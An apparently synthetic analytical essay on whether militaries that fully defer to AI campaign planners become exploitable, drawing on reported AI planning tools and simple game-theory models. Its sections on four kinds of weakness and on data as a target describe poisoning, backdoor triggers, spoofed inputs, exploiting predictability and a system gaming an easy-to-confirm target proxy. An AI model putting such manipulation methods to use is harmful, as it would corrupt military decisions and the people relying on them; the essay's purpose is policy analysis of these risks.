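# Exploitability of militaries that fully defer to AI strategic planners

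## What full deference to an AI planner means, and what makes a planner exploitable

An AI planner assesses a military situation and proposes or chooses what forces should do at the level of campaigns and strategy. Full deference means routinely carrying out the planner's decisions, with no human review that could change them. Many writers on military AI expect rivalry to push armed forces towards full deference, because a command that stops to deliberate may lose to a faster one. One objection is that deference could make an army exploitable. If the planner's output always becomes the order, an enemy who can predict the planner, copy it, feed it false reports or confront it with something outside its training could steer the whole army. The harm from deference might then outweigh the benefit of speed, and competition might not favour it.

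No military has announced that it fully defers to an AI planner, so the evidence on both sides comes from game-playing programs, language models, staff exercises and the history of military deception, which resemble full deference only in part.

### What a planning staff does, and what AI does for it

A planning staff turns a mission from higher headquarters into orders that units can carry out. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide this work into four parts based on published doctrine. Mission analysis establishes what the force must achieve, with what means and under what limits. The staff then develops several candidate plans, called courses of action, and analyses them, often by wargaming each one against the enemy's likely moves. Finally, the commander chooses one and the staff writes the orders. Throughout this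 process, officers also build an estimate of the enemy by studying the terrain, then the enemy's capabilities, then the courses of action it might take. Park and colleagues stress the importance of this estimate, since a plan that answers the wrong enemy move can fail even if the staff did everything else well.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US commands plan air strikes, a cycle that takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first sorties. Staffs spend about 24 of those hours developing and ranking targets and about 30 matching weapons, aircraft and crews to them, with some overlap. They do much of this work in spreadsheets and slides. The timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and one of the two writers saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A military that could cut the three days to a few hours would have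 an obvious reason to do so.

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, three officers in a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, described for the Modern War Institute at West Point which parts of planning they gave to AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a first warning order within an hour. Another drafted the mission analysis. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation in front of a map for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the correct format. The executive officer used an AI tool to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early. The brigade wrote three complete orders, each in about 23 hours.

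The officers developed courses of action by hand, without AI, and the commander still chose the plan, accepted the risk and signed it. The officers also caught many errors in the drafts, including wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The exercise shows where AI fits into the planning sequence, but it is little evidence about campaign planning against an enemy who interferes, because a brigade fights battles rather than campaigns and nobody at Fort Polk was attacking the software.

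Students at the Marine Corps's staff college drew a similar line, using a language model more in mission analysis than in the later steps, according to an article in War on the Rocks. But the technology doesn't require staffs to draw the line there. Decision-support systems are software that analyses information and recommends options while a human formally decides. They go back to the 1970s, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a survey of mostly American products, found that governments and vendors had proposed AI for that purpose and also for forecasting which course of action would succeed. The brigade at Fort Polk left the central choices to humans because its officers thought that was right, but another staff under more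 pressure could decide otherwise.

### Advice, default acceptance and full deference

A command's deference to an AI planner is a matter of degree. The 2025 policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes a spectrum of practice, with more room left to the human at one end and to the machine at the other. Three points on that spectrum matter here.

When a planner only advises, officers review its proposals and often change or discard them, as the brigade staff did. Under default acceptance, a human can still reject a plan but rarely does. Under full deference, either no one reviews the plan or the review cannot change it.

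Default acceptance is the hardest of these to see from outside because on paper it looks like advice. Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, writes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that he has watched staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has usually framed the choice before a human sees it, by selecting the facts and ranking the options. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. The directive therefore gives commanders no rule on how closely to examine a recommended plan.

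How often a commander's orders differ from the planner's recommendations, and in which cases, is a better test of deference than the formal chain of approval. Suppose a commander changes one plan in a hundred. A rival who has found a way to make the planner go wrong needs the commander to leave the rigged plan unchanged. That may well happen if people trust the machine most when they are rushed, which would be a form of what psychologists call automation bias.

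A government could fully defer to a planner on how to conduct a campaign while still choosing its own war aims. Militaries have long deferred to machines on narrow tasks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. The comparison doesn't carry over very well to campaigns, because planning a campaign involves predicting what people will decide. Probasco and colleagues would trust such predictions much less than those based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. An enemy commander who learns what the planner has predicted can change his mind.

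### What militaries use now

The United States has the longest public record. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, its forces began building the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a program for scheduling the transport of people and supplies, in the late 1980s. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to recognise objects in surveillance imagery. That project grew into the Maven Smart System, now the best-known American decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace its spread. A first trial by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020 did not go well, but by 2022 a team of 20 was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences at every combatant command by early 2026. News reports credit Maven with part of the pace of American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Admiral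 Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

Nearly all of that is targeting. Choosing what to hit next comes well after deciding what the campaign is for, and an AI that is superb at choosing targets may have no part in that earlier decision.

Thunderforge comes closer to planning. Defense One (2025) reported that US Indo-Pacific Command had begun work on it that year with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft as contractors, and that European Command would use it too. *Media Monitor* (2026), an aggregator's item from October, describes it as in use at both commands. It also repeats a claim, used to promote a Scale AI e-book, that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality in tests by an unnamed research organisation. Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses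 of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, gives the same 36% as a saving in "strategic and operational planning time", although mission analysis is only one step of planning. The figure warrants the usual caution because it comes from a vendor.

The US military has meanwhile begun using general-purpose language models in campaign planning. The Council on Foreign Relations article *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI from managing battles to helping senior officials with scenario planning, courses of action and wargames, though it describes military adoption as still in its infancy. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with three AI tools. Staff checked the tools' output, a procedure one organiser called "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command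 APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*).

Denzel's account of US Forces Japan is the most informative because it shows what the models contributed and how the command used it. Planners there worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven, and they tried other models through a service called Ask Sage. They asked the models for ways to frame the command's roles and missions. Each framing was tidy but broke down somewhere, usually because it subordinated one of the command's roles to another. The planners eventually advised their commander to stop looking for a single framing and accept three separate roles. The models' proposals mattered a great deal, but the command adopted none of them, so it was using the models purely for advice, at the level where an AI planner would operate.

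AI's role in the raid on Venezuela of 3 January 2026 is less clear. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, from March 2026, reports that Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the operation. It does not specify the tools' tasks, which could have ranged from summarising documents to comparing courses of action. By the time the article was published, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and was trying to replace them, but planners, including some in the Middle East, were still using them.

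Technical specialists at US Transportation Command have built dozens of applications, including AI bots, alongside the people who run wartime transport (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 4 November 2026). Japan's forces do not yet use AI in command and control, but the government is considering American systems such as Maven, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*日本研議引進美國AI系統 強化自衛隊統籌能力*). Under one proposal, a Japanese model would choose which of several American systems to use in a given situation, so the result would depend on the judgment of two machines.

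None of this is full deference. In the cases described in any detail, officers can reject what the software proposes, and senior commanders insist that they must be able to. Major General John Cogbill of the 11th Airborne Division told a conference in May 2026 that AI cannot take over command responsibility or the acceptance of risk (DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026)). But such public statements are easy to make, and Denzel's remark about staffs suggests that some headquarters already drift towards accepting the software's proposals by default. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude. Park and colleagues found little public evidence on how mature various countries' automated planning systems are.

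### Dominant strategies and exploitability

Whether a military benefits from deferring depends on what its rival does. In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that does better than the alternatives whatever the rival does. The strict form of the competition argument is that deference is dominant, so a military should defer whether or not its rival does. A player's exploitability, also a game theory term, is how much more an opponent who knows its strategy can gain against it than against perfect play.

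Suppose a defender has one guard and two places to protect, North and South. An attacker strikes one of them, and gains 1 if that place is unguarded and 0 otherwise. Neither posting is dominant, because the better choice depends on where the attacker strikes. The defender's best strategy is to toss a fair coin before each raid. The attacker then finds its target unguarded half the time wherever it strikes, so it gains 0.5 on average.

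If a planner guards North with probability *p*, a strike on North gains 1 − *p* on average and a strike on South gains *p*. An attacker who knows *p* picks the target with the larger average gain. The planner's exploitability is that gain minus the 0.5 an attacker would average against perfect play.

| Planner guards North | Informed attacker strikes | Attacker's average gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
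| 50% of the time | either place | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | South | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| always | South | 1 | 0.5 |

Only an attacker who knows the habit collects the extra gain. An attacker who picks a target at random gets 0.5 against all three planners, so a military could use the worst of them for years against uninformed enemies and see nothing wrong. The coin-tossing planner's method does not have to be secret, because an enemy with a complete copy of its software still gains only 0.5, provided the enemy cannot see how the coin fell. Exploiting a habit is also risky, because an attacker who strikes South every time gains nothing once the defender notices and moves the guard. If the command never overrides its planner, however, the guard will move only if the planner adapts by itself.

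The same game shows the trade-off between speed and exploitability. Suppose that a human staff tosses the fair coin but works slowly, so that the guard arrives too late in 30% of raids. The attacker's expected gain is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65, whatever the attacker knows. A fast planner that guards North 70% of the time loses 0.5 on average to an uninformed attacker and 0.7 to an informed one. It does better than the human staff only against the uninformed attacker, so deferring to it is not dominant. If the attacker has learned the planner's habit with probability *q*, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2*q*, and the planner is the better choice as long as *q* is below 0.75. For a planner that always guards North, the break-even point is only 0.3. Much of the dispute over full deference is about the real-world counterparts of these quantities, namely how much speed is worth, how bad the planner's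 habits are, and how likely a rival is to discover them.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a real planner, because in a real war targets differ in value, both sides can lose at once, and no one knows what perfect play would be. Researchers can instead search for a way to beat a given system. If they find one, the system is at least that exploitable, but if they don't, a better search might still succeed.

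### Four kinds of weakness

The weakness shown in the table is predictability. A planner can be predictable without making poor choices, since guarding North seven times in ten could be sensible if North were the likelier target. To exploit it, the enemy needs only a long enough record of its past choices, or a working copy. Language models may be predictable in this way. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that their developers optimise them for the most likely, idealised response, and Denzel found that they favour balanced plans with evenly weighted objectives. An enemy who could count on balanced plans would know that a massed attack on any single sector was unlikely. But both men were talking about staff work, where no opponent was trying to exploit these tendencies. The textbook remedy is to randomise, but a commander with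 only one usable bridge cannot randomise where to cross.

A hidden blunder is a gross error that appears only in rare circumstances. For example, a planner might toss the fair coin before every raid but send the guard home whenever a truck stands at a certain crossroads. Its record would look perfect, and an enemy could watch it for years without learning anything useful. To find the flaw, someone would have to search through a great many odd situations, which is far easier with a copy of the planner to experiment on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that militaries generally lack tools to detect AI failures automatically, and that image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. The errors at Fort Polk, wrong facts in polished prose, were a related but milder problem. Nobody provoked them, whereas an enemy who knew of a hidden blunder could trigger it when it suited him.

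A planner with corrupted inputs may reason well from false information. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish poisoning the data from which a model learns, feeding it misleading inputs such as spoofed sensor readings during operations, and tampering with the model so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears. That kind of tampering amounts to planting a hidden blunder. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, raised the possibility of a rogue developer poisoning a model when he explained his worries about depending on a single supplier. Militaries deceived enemy headquarters long before computers existed, and human staffs have been fooled many times, so the argument about deference depends on whether a planner is easier or harder to fool than the staff it replaces.

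A planner can fail in unfamiliar situations even if it has no exploitable habit or secret trigger and receives no false reports. Engineers call a change in conditions from those in the training data distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people behaved. An image classifier that learned to find tanks in a European winter may miss them in a desert. In an example closer to planning, Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system rewarded for agreeing with existing doctrine could do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Such situations arise naturally in war, but an enemy can also create them deliberately with a new weapon or method, while knowing almost nothing about the planner. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026)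 therefore urges the US military to test its AI against battlefield conditions that were not in its training data.

These weaknesses overlap, since unfamiliar situations are a likely place for hidden blunders to appear. But each weakness needs separate treatment, because fixing one may not fix the others. Choosing the guard's post at random makes the planner harder to predict but doesn't protect it from forged sightings, and accurate data doesn't make it less predictable. Human review also catches some problems better than others. An officer reviewing the plan might well ask why the guard has gone home, but if he has only the forged report that the planner read, he will probably approve the plan.

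## The case that competition forces militaries to defer

These weaknesses may not matter much if a military that keeps human judgment loses anyway. The competition argument starts from that possibility, and its best-known statement is a question Robert Work asked in 2016, when he was US deputy secretary of defense. He asked what the United States should do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" while American machines still only helped humans, and the Terminators turned out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) makes this question central to its account of military competition. Its author, Paul Scharre, is a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

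Work conceded in advance the usual objection to military AI, that the machines make mistakes. But a mediocre order that reaches the troops within an hour can be more useful than a good one that takes three days, because the enemy has moved by the time the good one arrives.

In 2017 Work said that the United States would not design weapons that decide what target to hit, and Breaking Defense (2017) reported that he counted on the Pentagon's slow, conservative testing to keep machines predictable. According to Defense One (2018), he wanted narrow AI that could compose courses of action for a set task and choose among them. So he was more willing to let a machine choose a plan than a target, although the choice of plan can determine far more. He may have had small tactical tasks in mind.

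Ten years after Work's question, the Pentagon's leadership has turned a version of the worry into policy. In his AI strategy, one of three memoranda of 9 January 2026 reviewed in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its operators intend. The memorandum directs the department's AI office to rank many of its projects by speed and impact, with monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary (Department of War (2026)). Hegseth was writing about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast a planner decides in battle, but he made the same tradeoff as in Work's question, preferring a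 flawed machine now to a better one too late.

### The battlefield singularity

Work's question leaves commanders a choice, even if an unpleasant one, but some Chinese military writers have imagined a war in which they have none. Chen Hanghui of the People's Liberation Army's Army Command College wrote in 2016 that combat would keep accelerating until it reached a "singularity", when people can no longer follow events and have to hand most decisions to machines. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre discusses this alongside an American version of the idea from the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, who coined the term "hyperwar".

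Scharre describes how machine control of warfare might spread from automatic air defences such as Patriot. A human commander can direct only three to five subordinate units, which is why armies have squads, platoons and companies, but an AI system might coordinate thousands of drones at once. If that worked on a large scale, other militaries might have to copy it to survive. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 that humans would then resemble coaches on the sideline, able to change the general guidance but not to step in during play.

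This is speculation, as Scharre acknowledges, and he puts warfare by massed swarms decades away, if it comes at all. The existing examples also come from narrow tasks such as missile defence and share trading, where milliseconds matter. A campaign is slower because fuel and ammunition have to travel by road and sea, and faster planning can't make them travel faster. But staff work causes much of the delay in the 72-hour air-planning cycle, so a faster planner could shorten it.

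Strategic decisions are most likely to face very short deadlines in the opening hours of a war. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land where Poland borders Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has minutes to choose, with no time to verify the report or look up the contingency plans. They expect such a commander to depend on the machine's judgment. The commander in this scenario defers fully to the AI even though nobody has adopted full deference as a policy.

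### How review shrinks to a click

A military could also reach full deference gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes humans losing control through a series of small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. Once automated operations set the pace, an organisation needs more automation just to keep up, and a force that tried to remove its AI would be outmatched. A human remains in the loop, but the job has become a reflexive "accept, accept, accept". Wang ran Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor, when the paper appeared, so he had both a close view of military adoption and a commercial interest in it.

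The three would relax human approval of individual low-level engagements but still require it for severe or escalatory attacks, as a backstop against a "flash war" that starts from a small machine error. This distinction is easier to apply to a missile launch than to a campaign plan, because a plan may consist of a hundred modest moves, none of them escalatory alone, that together convince the enemy an invasion has begun.

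Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay from the National Defense University, seeks to keep both speed and responsibility. She wants command systems that let people exercise authority "at machine speed", with human involvement rising and falling as the tempo and the danger of escalation change. No human can examine a plan that fast, so in the fastest phases this authority would have to consist largely of limits set beforehand. Annett does recommend building legal and policy constraints into the software. Such limits could prevent some disasters, but a command that cannot change the planner's decisions within them is still fully deferring there.

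The most recent version of the argument concerns the wider race to build AI more capable than humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country in this race risks being overtaken, provoking a war, or losing control of what it builds. Only a short part of the paper deals with command. There they argue that a race would speed up military automation and leave less time to decide in a crisis, and that leaders who don't see the systems' limits could come to rely on them too much. They add that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. If they are right, the pressure to defer could be strongest on the side that is already behind, and its rival would then face Work's question even if it had been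 content to wait.

### The deference game

A small game with invented numbers shows the logic. Two militaries, A and B, each choose whether to keep human judgment or defer to an AI planner. Each cell lists A's result first.

| | B keeps human judgment | B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human judgment** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **A defers** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If both militaries keep human judgment, neither gains on the other. If only one defers, it gains 2 at the other's expense because it decides faster. If both defer, the speed advantages cancel out, and each loses 1 because two AI planners are reacting to each other in a war that no one can easily slow down.

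If B keeps human judgment, A gets 2 by deferring and 0 by not deferring. If B defers, A gets −1 by deferring and −2 by not deferring. Deferring is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defer and get −1, although both would have got 0 if they had kept their officers in charge. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a race to the bottom, a competition in which each side gives up a safeguard because the other might, leaving both worse off.

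Recognizing the trap does not let either military escape it. If only one returns to human judgment, its payoff falls from −1 to −2. If both agree to keep humans in charge, each can gain 2 by cheating, and cheating would be hard to detect because deferring to an AI can look like merely taking its advice. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down more than 9% in five minutes. American regulators could respond by imposing automatic trading halts on every firm, but, as Scharre points out, no authority has such power over states.

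Repeated play could help both sides avoid deferring. Suppose they play the game indefinitely, see each other's choices, and respond to any breach by deferring from then on. A side that cheats then gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round. Both sides can keep their payoffs at 0 if each values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Peacetime rivalry somewhat resembles this repeated game, but a war that might be decided in its first week does not.

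The result also depends on how bad mutual deference is. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional scenario in which the United States and China both rely on strategic AI systems and millions die in a limited nuclear exchange, after which each government insists that it was only reacting to the other. The scenario isn't evidence of what would happen, but such an outcome would be far worse than the −1 assigned to mutual deference. If that payoff were −10, a military facing a rival that defers would do better to keep human judgment and lose 2, so deferring would no longer be dominant. Each side would like to be the only one that defers, and each would have a reason to commit first in the hope that the other backs down. The dilemma therefore requires mutual deference to be worse than mutual restraint but better than defeat. Governments may well see it that way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the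 Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to explain why officials might accept a large risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### What the argument assumes

The payoff of 2 for deferring alone rests on three premises: the AI plans better than the human staff against an opponent who adapts to it, human review does more harm than good, and the rival cannot benefit from knowing that the other side defers.

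Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that AI can take account of enemy moves as they happen, whereas conventional contingency plans resemble flow charts that soon go out of date. This is a good reason to expect an AI planner to adapt to the enemy, but it doesn't show how well the planner would perform after the enemy had spent a year adapting to it. A military could win every exercise and still not know.

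The case for skipping human review is strongest where seconds count. A ship's crew that stopped to discuss each incoming missile would not survive long enough to respond. Automation has had drawbacks even there, since Patriot batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. In campaign planning, an hour's delay matters less and a human may catch more errors. The officers at Fort Polk, for example, found phase lines in reverse order. Scharre argued in 2021 that humans and machines together would make the best decisions, given the limitations of AI at the time, and that the machine's advantage was speed. On that view, review improves the plan, but militaries have to decide whether the improvement is worth the delay. Better AI planners would make review less worthwhile. Garry Kasparov, who pioneered chess played by human and computer together, expects the human's role to shrink to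 supervision as the machines improve.

The premise that a rival cannot profit from the deference gets the least attention. Work asks how fast and how well the Terminators decide, but not what an enemy might do on learning that nobody would overrule them. Rendall and colleagues list the vulnerability of advanced AI systems to manipulation by adversaries among their worries about automated nuclear decisions. Annett considers the attacker's side and writes that advantage in this kind of warfare comes from steering an opponent's behaviour towards predictable pathways. An army that always obeys its planner seems easy to steer. If deferring gives the rival something to exploit, the payoffs in the table change and deferring may no longer be the dominant strategy.

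Militaries could defer even if some of these premises are false. Scharre told Rodriguez that what works on the battlefield will decide how armies change, but that nobody knows what works until they fight. Until then, commanders act on the payoffs they expect. If two governments both believe the table's payoffs, both will defer, and a flaw in their planners may not show until the first serious war. The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction of what militaries will do than as advice on what they should do. Current beliefs are mixed. Hegseth's memorandum points toward deferring, while Scharre finds a strong conviction among senior American officers that humans should stay in the loop.

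### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre has long objected to calling this competition an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast under pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10% and as much as 25%. Military AI did not come close to meeting this definition. One estimate put American defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, and in 2025 Scharre still put AI's share at roughly 1%. He also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He sees a competition in adoption, in which the winner will be the military that works out how best to use tools that both sides can get.

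The objection is sound within its limits, but the pressure to defer remains because deferring requires almost no new spending. A command that already has a planner can stop reviewing the planner's plans without buying anything, and will save some officers' time. Scharre accepts much of this. He describes an "arms race in speed", using the term as biologists do for predators and prey that keep evolving to outrun each other with no lasting gain to either. Hegseth's memorandum also fits the idea of a race to adopt AI better than that of a race to spend on it, since he wants adoption rates measured as "decisive variables", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

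Scharre's historical evidence that militaries cut corners only partly supports the competition argument. The development programme for the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash killing 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that a military will drop a safeguard under pressure, but that pressure can come from its own budget office.

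The label matters in practice. Scharre advises governments to stop talking about an arms race because such talk may lead others to take shortcuts. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Applied to deference, this advice assumes a different game from the one in the table, where each side defers whatever it expects of the other and reassurance is therefore useless. Reassurance can work only if deferring alone is worse than mutual restraint, for instance because commanders value control over their own forces more than the extra speed. If the 2 in the table were any number below 0, each side would do best to keep human judgment as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and to defer once it lost that trust. Work's question fits this second game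 just as well, because he asked only how to respond to competitors who had already turned to machines.

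## The case that deference gives a rival something to exploit

When a military defers to an AI planner, its rival can study the planner and learn how to make it go wrong, an option the deference game leaves out.

### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose that military situations come in ten equally common kinds, and that an AI planner does 3 points better than a human staff in nine of them and 20 points worse in the tenth. (These numbers are invented, like those in the game.) The AI is 0.7 points ahead on average, so it would probably win a long series of exercises. But it stays ahead only if the tenth kind makes up less than about 13% of cases. An enemy who could create that kind of situation in one campaign out of seven would make the AI worse on average than the human staff, even if he were not a good planner himself. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs in roughly this way.

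An exercise score depends on situations the organisers chose, but in a war the enemy chooses some of the situations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that adversaries will turn reliance on autonomous systems into "a targetable vulnerability".

Any headquarters that uses an AI planner runs this risk, but full deference makes it worse because nobody is left to stop a bad plan. An officer who caught one rigged plan in three would cut the expected loss from such plans by a third. The usual example of a human check is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer. In 1983 his early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses the case to argue that a state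 with complete trust in AI warning might keep fewer watch officers or none. Petrov's case differs from campaign planning because nobody was trying to fool the Soviet system, and a single alarm is probably easier to doubt than a long and plausible plan.

Full deference also makes the planner easier to study, because an enemy can learn from every operation how the planner responds. The enemy can experiment with little effort by shifting a battalion and seeing what happens. If officers sometimes changed the plans, the enemy couldn't tell which choices were the planner's.

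Third, a military that fully defers loses the chance to repair the system. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, revives an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made in 1985 about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned automatic shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas, who had resigned from the panel advising on the shield's battle-management software, argued that the software would depend on assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before using it. Other military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and during the Vietnam War they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to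 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

A campaign would usually give a fully deferring army time to correct its planner overnight, provided someone noticed the fault, so Parnas's argument applies best to the opening days of a war. He was also writing about the hand-written rules of the 1980s. Lindsay grants that machine learning seems less brittle than those rules, but thinks war is as complex as ever and that software still does badly in rare and unpredictable situations.

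### Data and judgment as targets

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, had earlier developed a broader argument with Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI. They set it out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a Brookings Institution paper, and again in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), in the journal International Security. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in what the data leave out, such as the likely position of an unseen unit. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

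Machine learning has made prediction cheap. When a good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. People use prediction with data and judgment, so an army that relies on AI comes to depend more on both. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short version of the article in The National Interest, says this gives enemies more reason to attack the army's data and judgment.

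Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to poison data, spread more disinformation, and "change the problem" by inventing tactics that are hard to detect or pursuing aims that nobody anticipated. An enemy might also present targets that are morally harder to strike, or try to split an alliance. They therefore doubt the common forecast that AI will make wars short, and think that wars fought with AI could drag on without a clear result.

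They argue that machines have the advantage where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and that people have it where data are sparse and goals are hard to settle, as in strategy and command. Planning is a mixed case, in which they would have people guide and audit the machine. An AI planner, as defined here, would do both planning and strategy, so on their account full deference would put a machine in charge of work it is poorly suited to.

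But their argument only partly supports the case against full deference, because they don't expect militaries to adopt it. They expect enemies to attack the judgment of officers, politicians and allies. An army that always obeys its planner has made much of its judgment in advance, through the goals developers gave the software, so propaganda that frightened its generals would change its operations less. The enemy would look for places where the software's goals differ from the government's. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe one such difference, in which a system learns to choose targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. An enemy who noticed this could put out many cheap, conspicuous vehicles to draw attacks away from more valuable targets.

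An analysis published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, forecasts that the line between prediction and judgment will blur as commanders come to depend on AI at every level. If the options an AI planner offers also shape what the commander wants, an enemy who manipulates the planner can influence the commander's judgment. In Georgia Tech's announcement of the 2022 article, Lindsay also asked when militaries would automate judgment and whether some parts of it would always resist automation.

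### Adding exploitation to the game

Let *x* be the extra loss a military should expect from exploitation if it defers rather than keeping human judgment. This is an average over all the ways a war might go, including those in which the rival never finds a flaw. Subtracting *x* from each deferring side's results gives a new table, with A's result first.

| | B keeps human judgment | B defers |
|---|---|---|
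| **A keeps human judgment** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 − *x* |
| **A defers** | 2 − *x*, −2 | −1 − *x*, −1 − *x* |

If B keeps human judgment, A gets 2 − *x* by deferring and 0 by keeping human judgment too, so deferring is better by 2 − *x*. If B defers, A gets −1 − *x* by deferring and −2 by keeping human judgment, so deferring is better by 1 − *x*. A rival might also gain what the deferring side loses. Adding that gain to the table would not change either side's best choice, as long as a military can profit equally from its rival's mistakes whether or not it defers itself.

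| Size of *x* | Best reply to a rival that keeps | Best reply to a rival that defers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defer | Defer | Both defer |
| Between 1 and 2 | Defer | Keep | Each prefers to do the opposite of the other |
| Above 2 | Keep | Keep | Both keep human judgment |

As long as *x* is below 1, exploitation does harm, but deferring is still the dominant strategy. At *x* = 0.5, both sides defer and each ends up with −1.5, which is worse than the −1 of the original game. An officer who warned that the planner had exploitable flaws would be right, but his country would still be worse off if it acted on the warning alone.

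When *x* is between 1 and 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. At *x* = 1.5, a military that defers alone gains 0.5 and its rival loses 2. The rival would lose 2.5 if it also deferred, so it keeps relying on its officers. That outcome is stable, and so is the reverse, but each side wants to be the one that defers.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent. If the rival defers with probability *d*, the average advantage of deferring is (1 − *d*)(2 − *x*) + *d*(1 − *x*), which simplifies to 2 − *x* − *d*. This is zero when *d* = 2 − *x*, so each side defers half the time at *x* = 1.5 and one time in ten at *x* = 1.9. Because governments don't make this choice at random, *d* makes more sense as a measure of each side's uncertainty about what the other will do.

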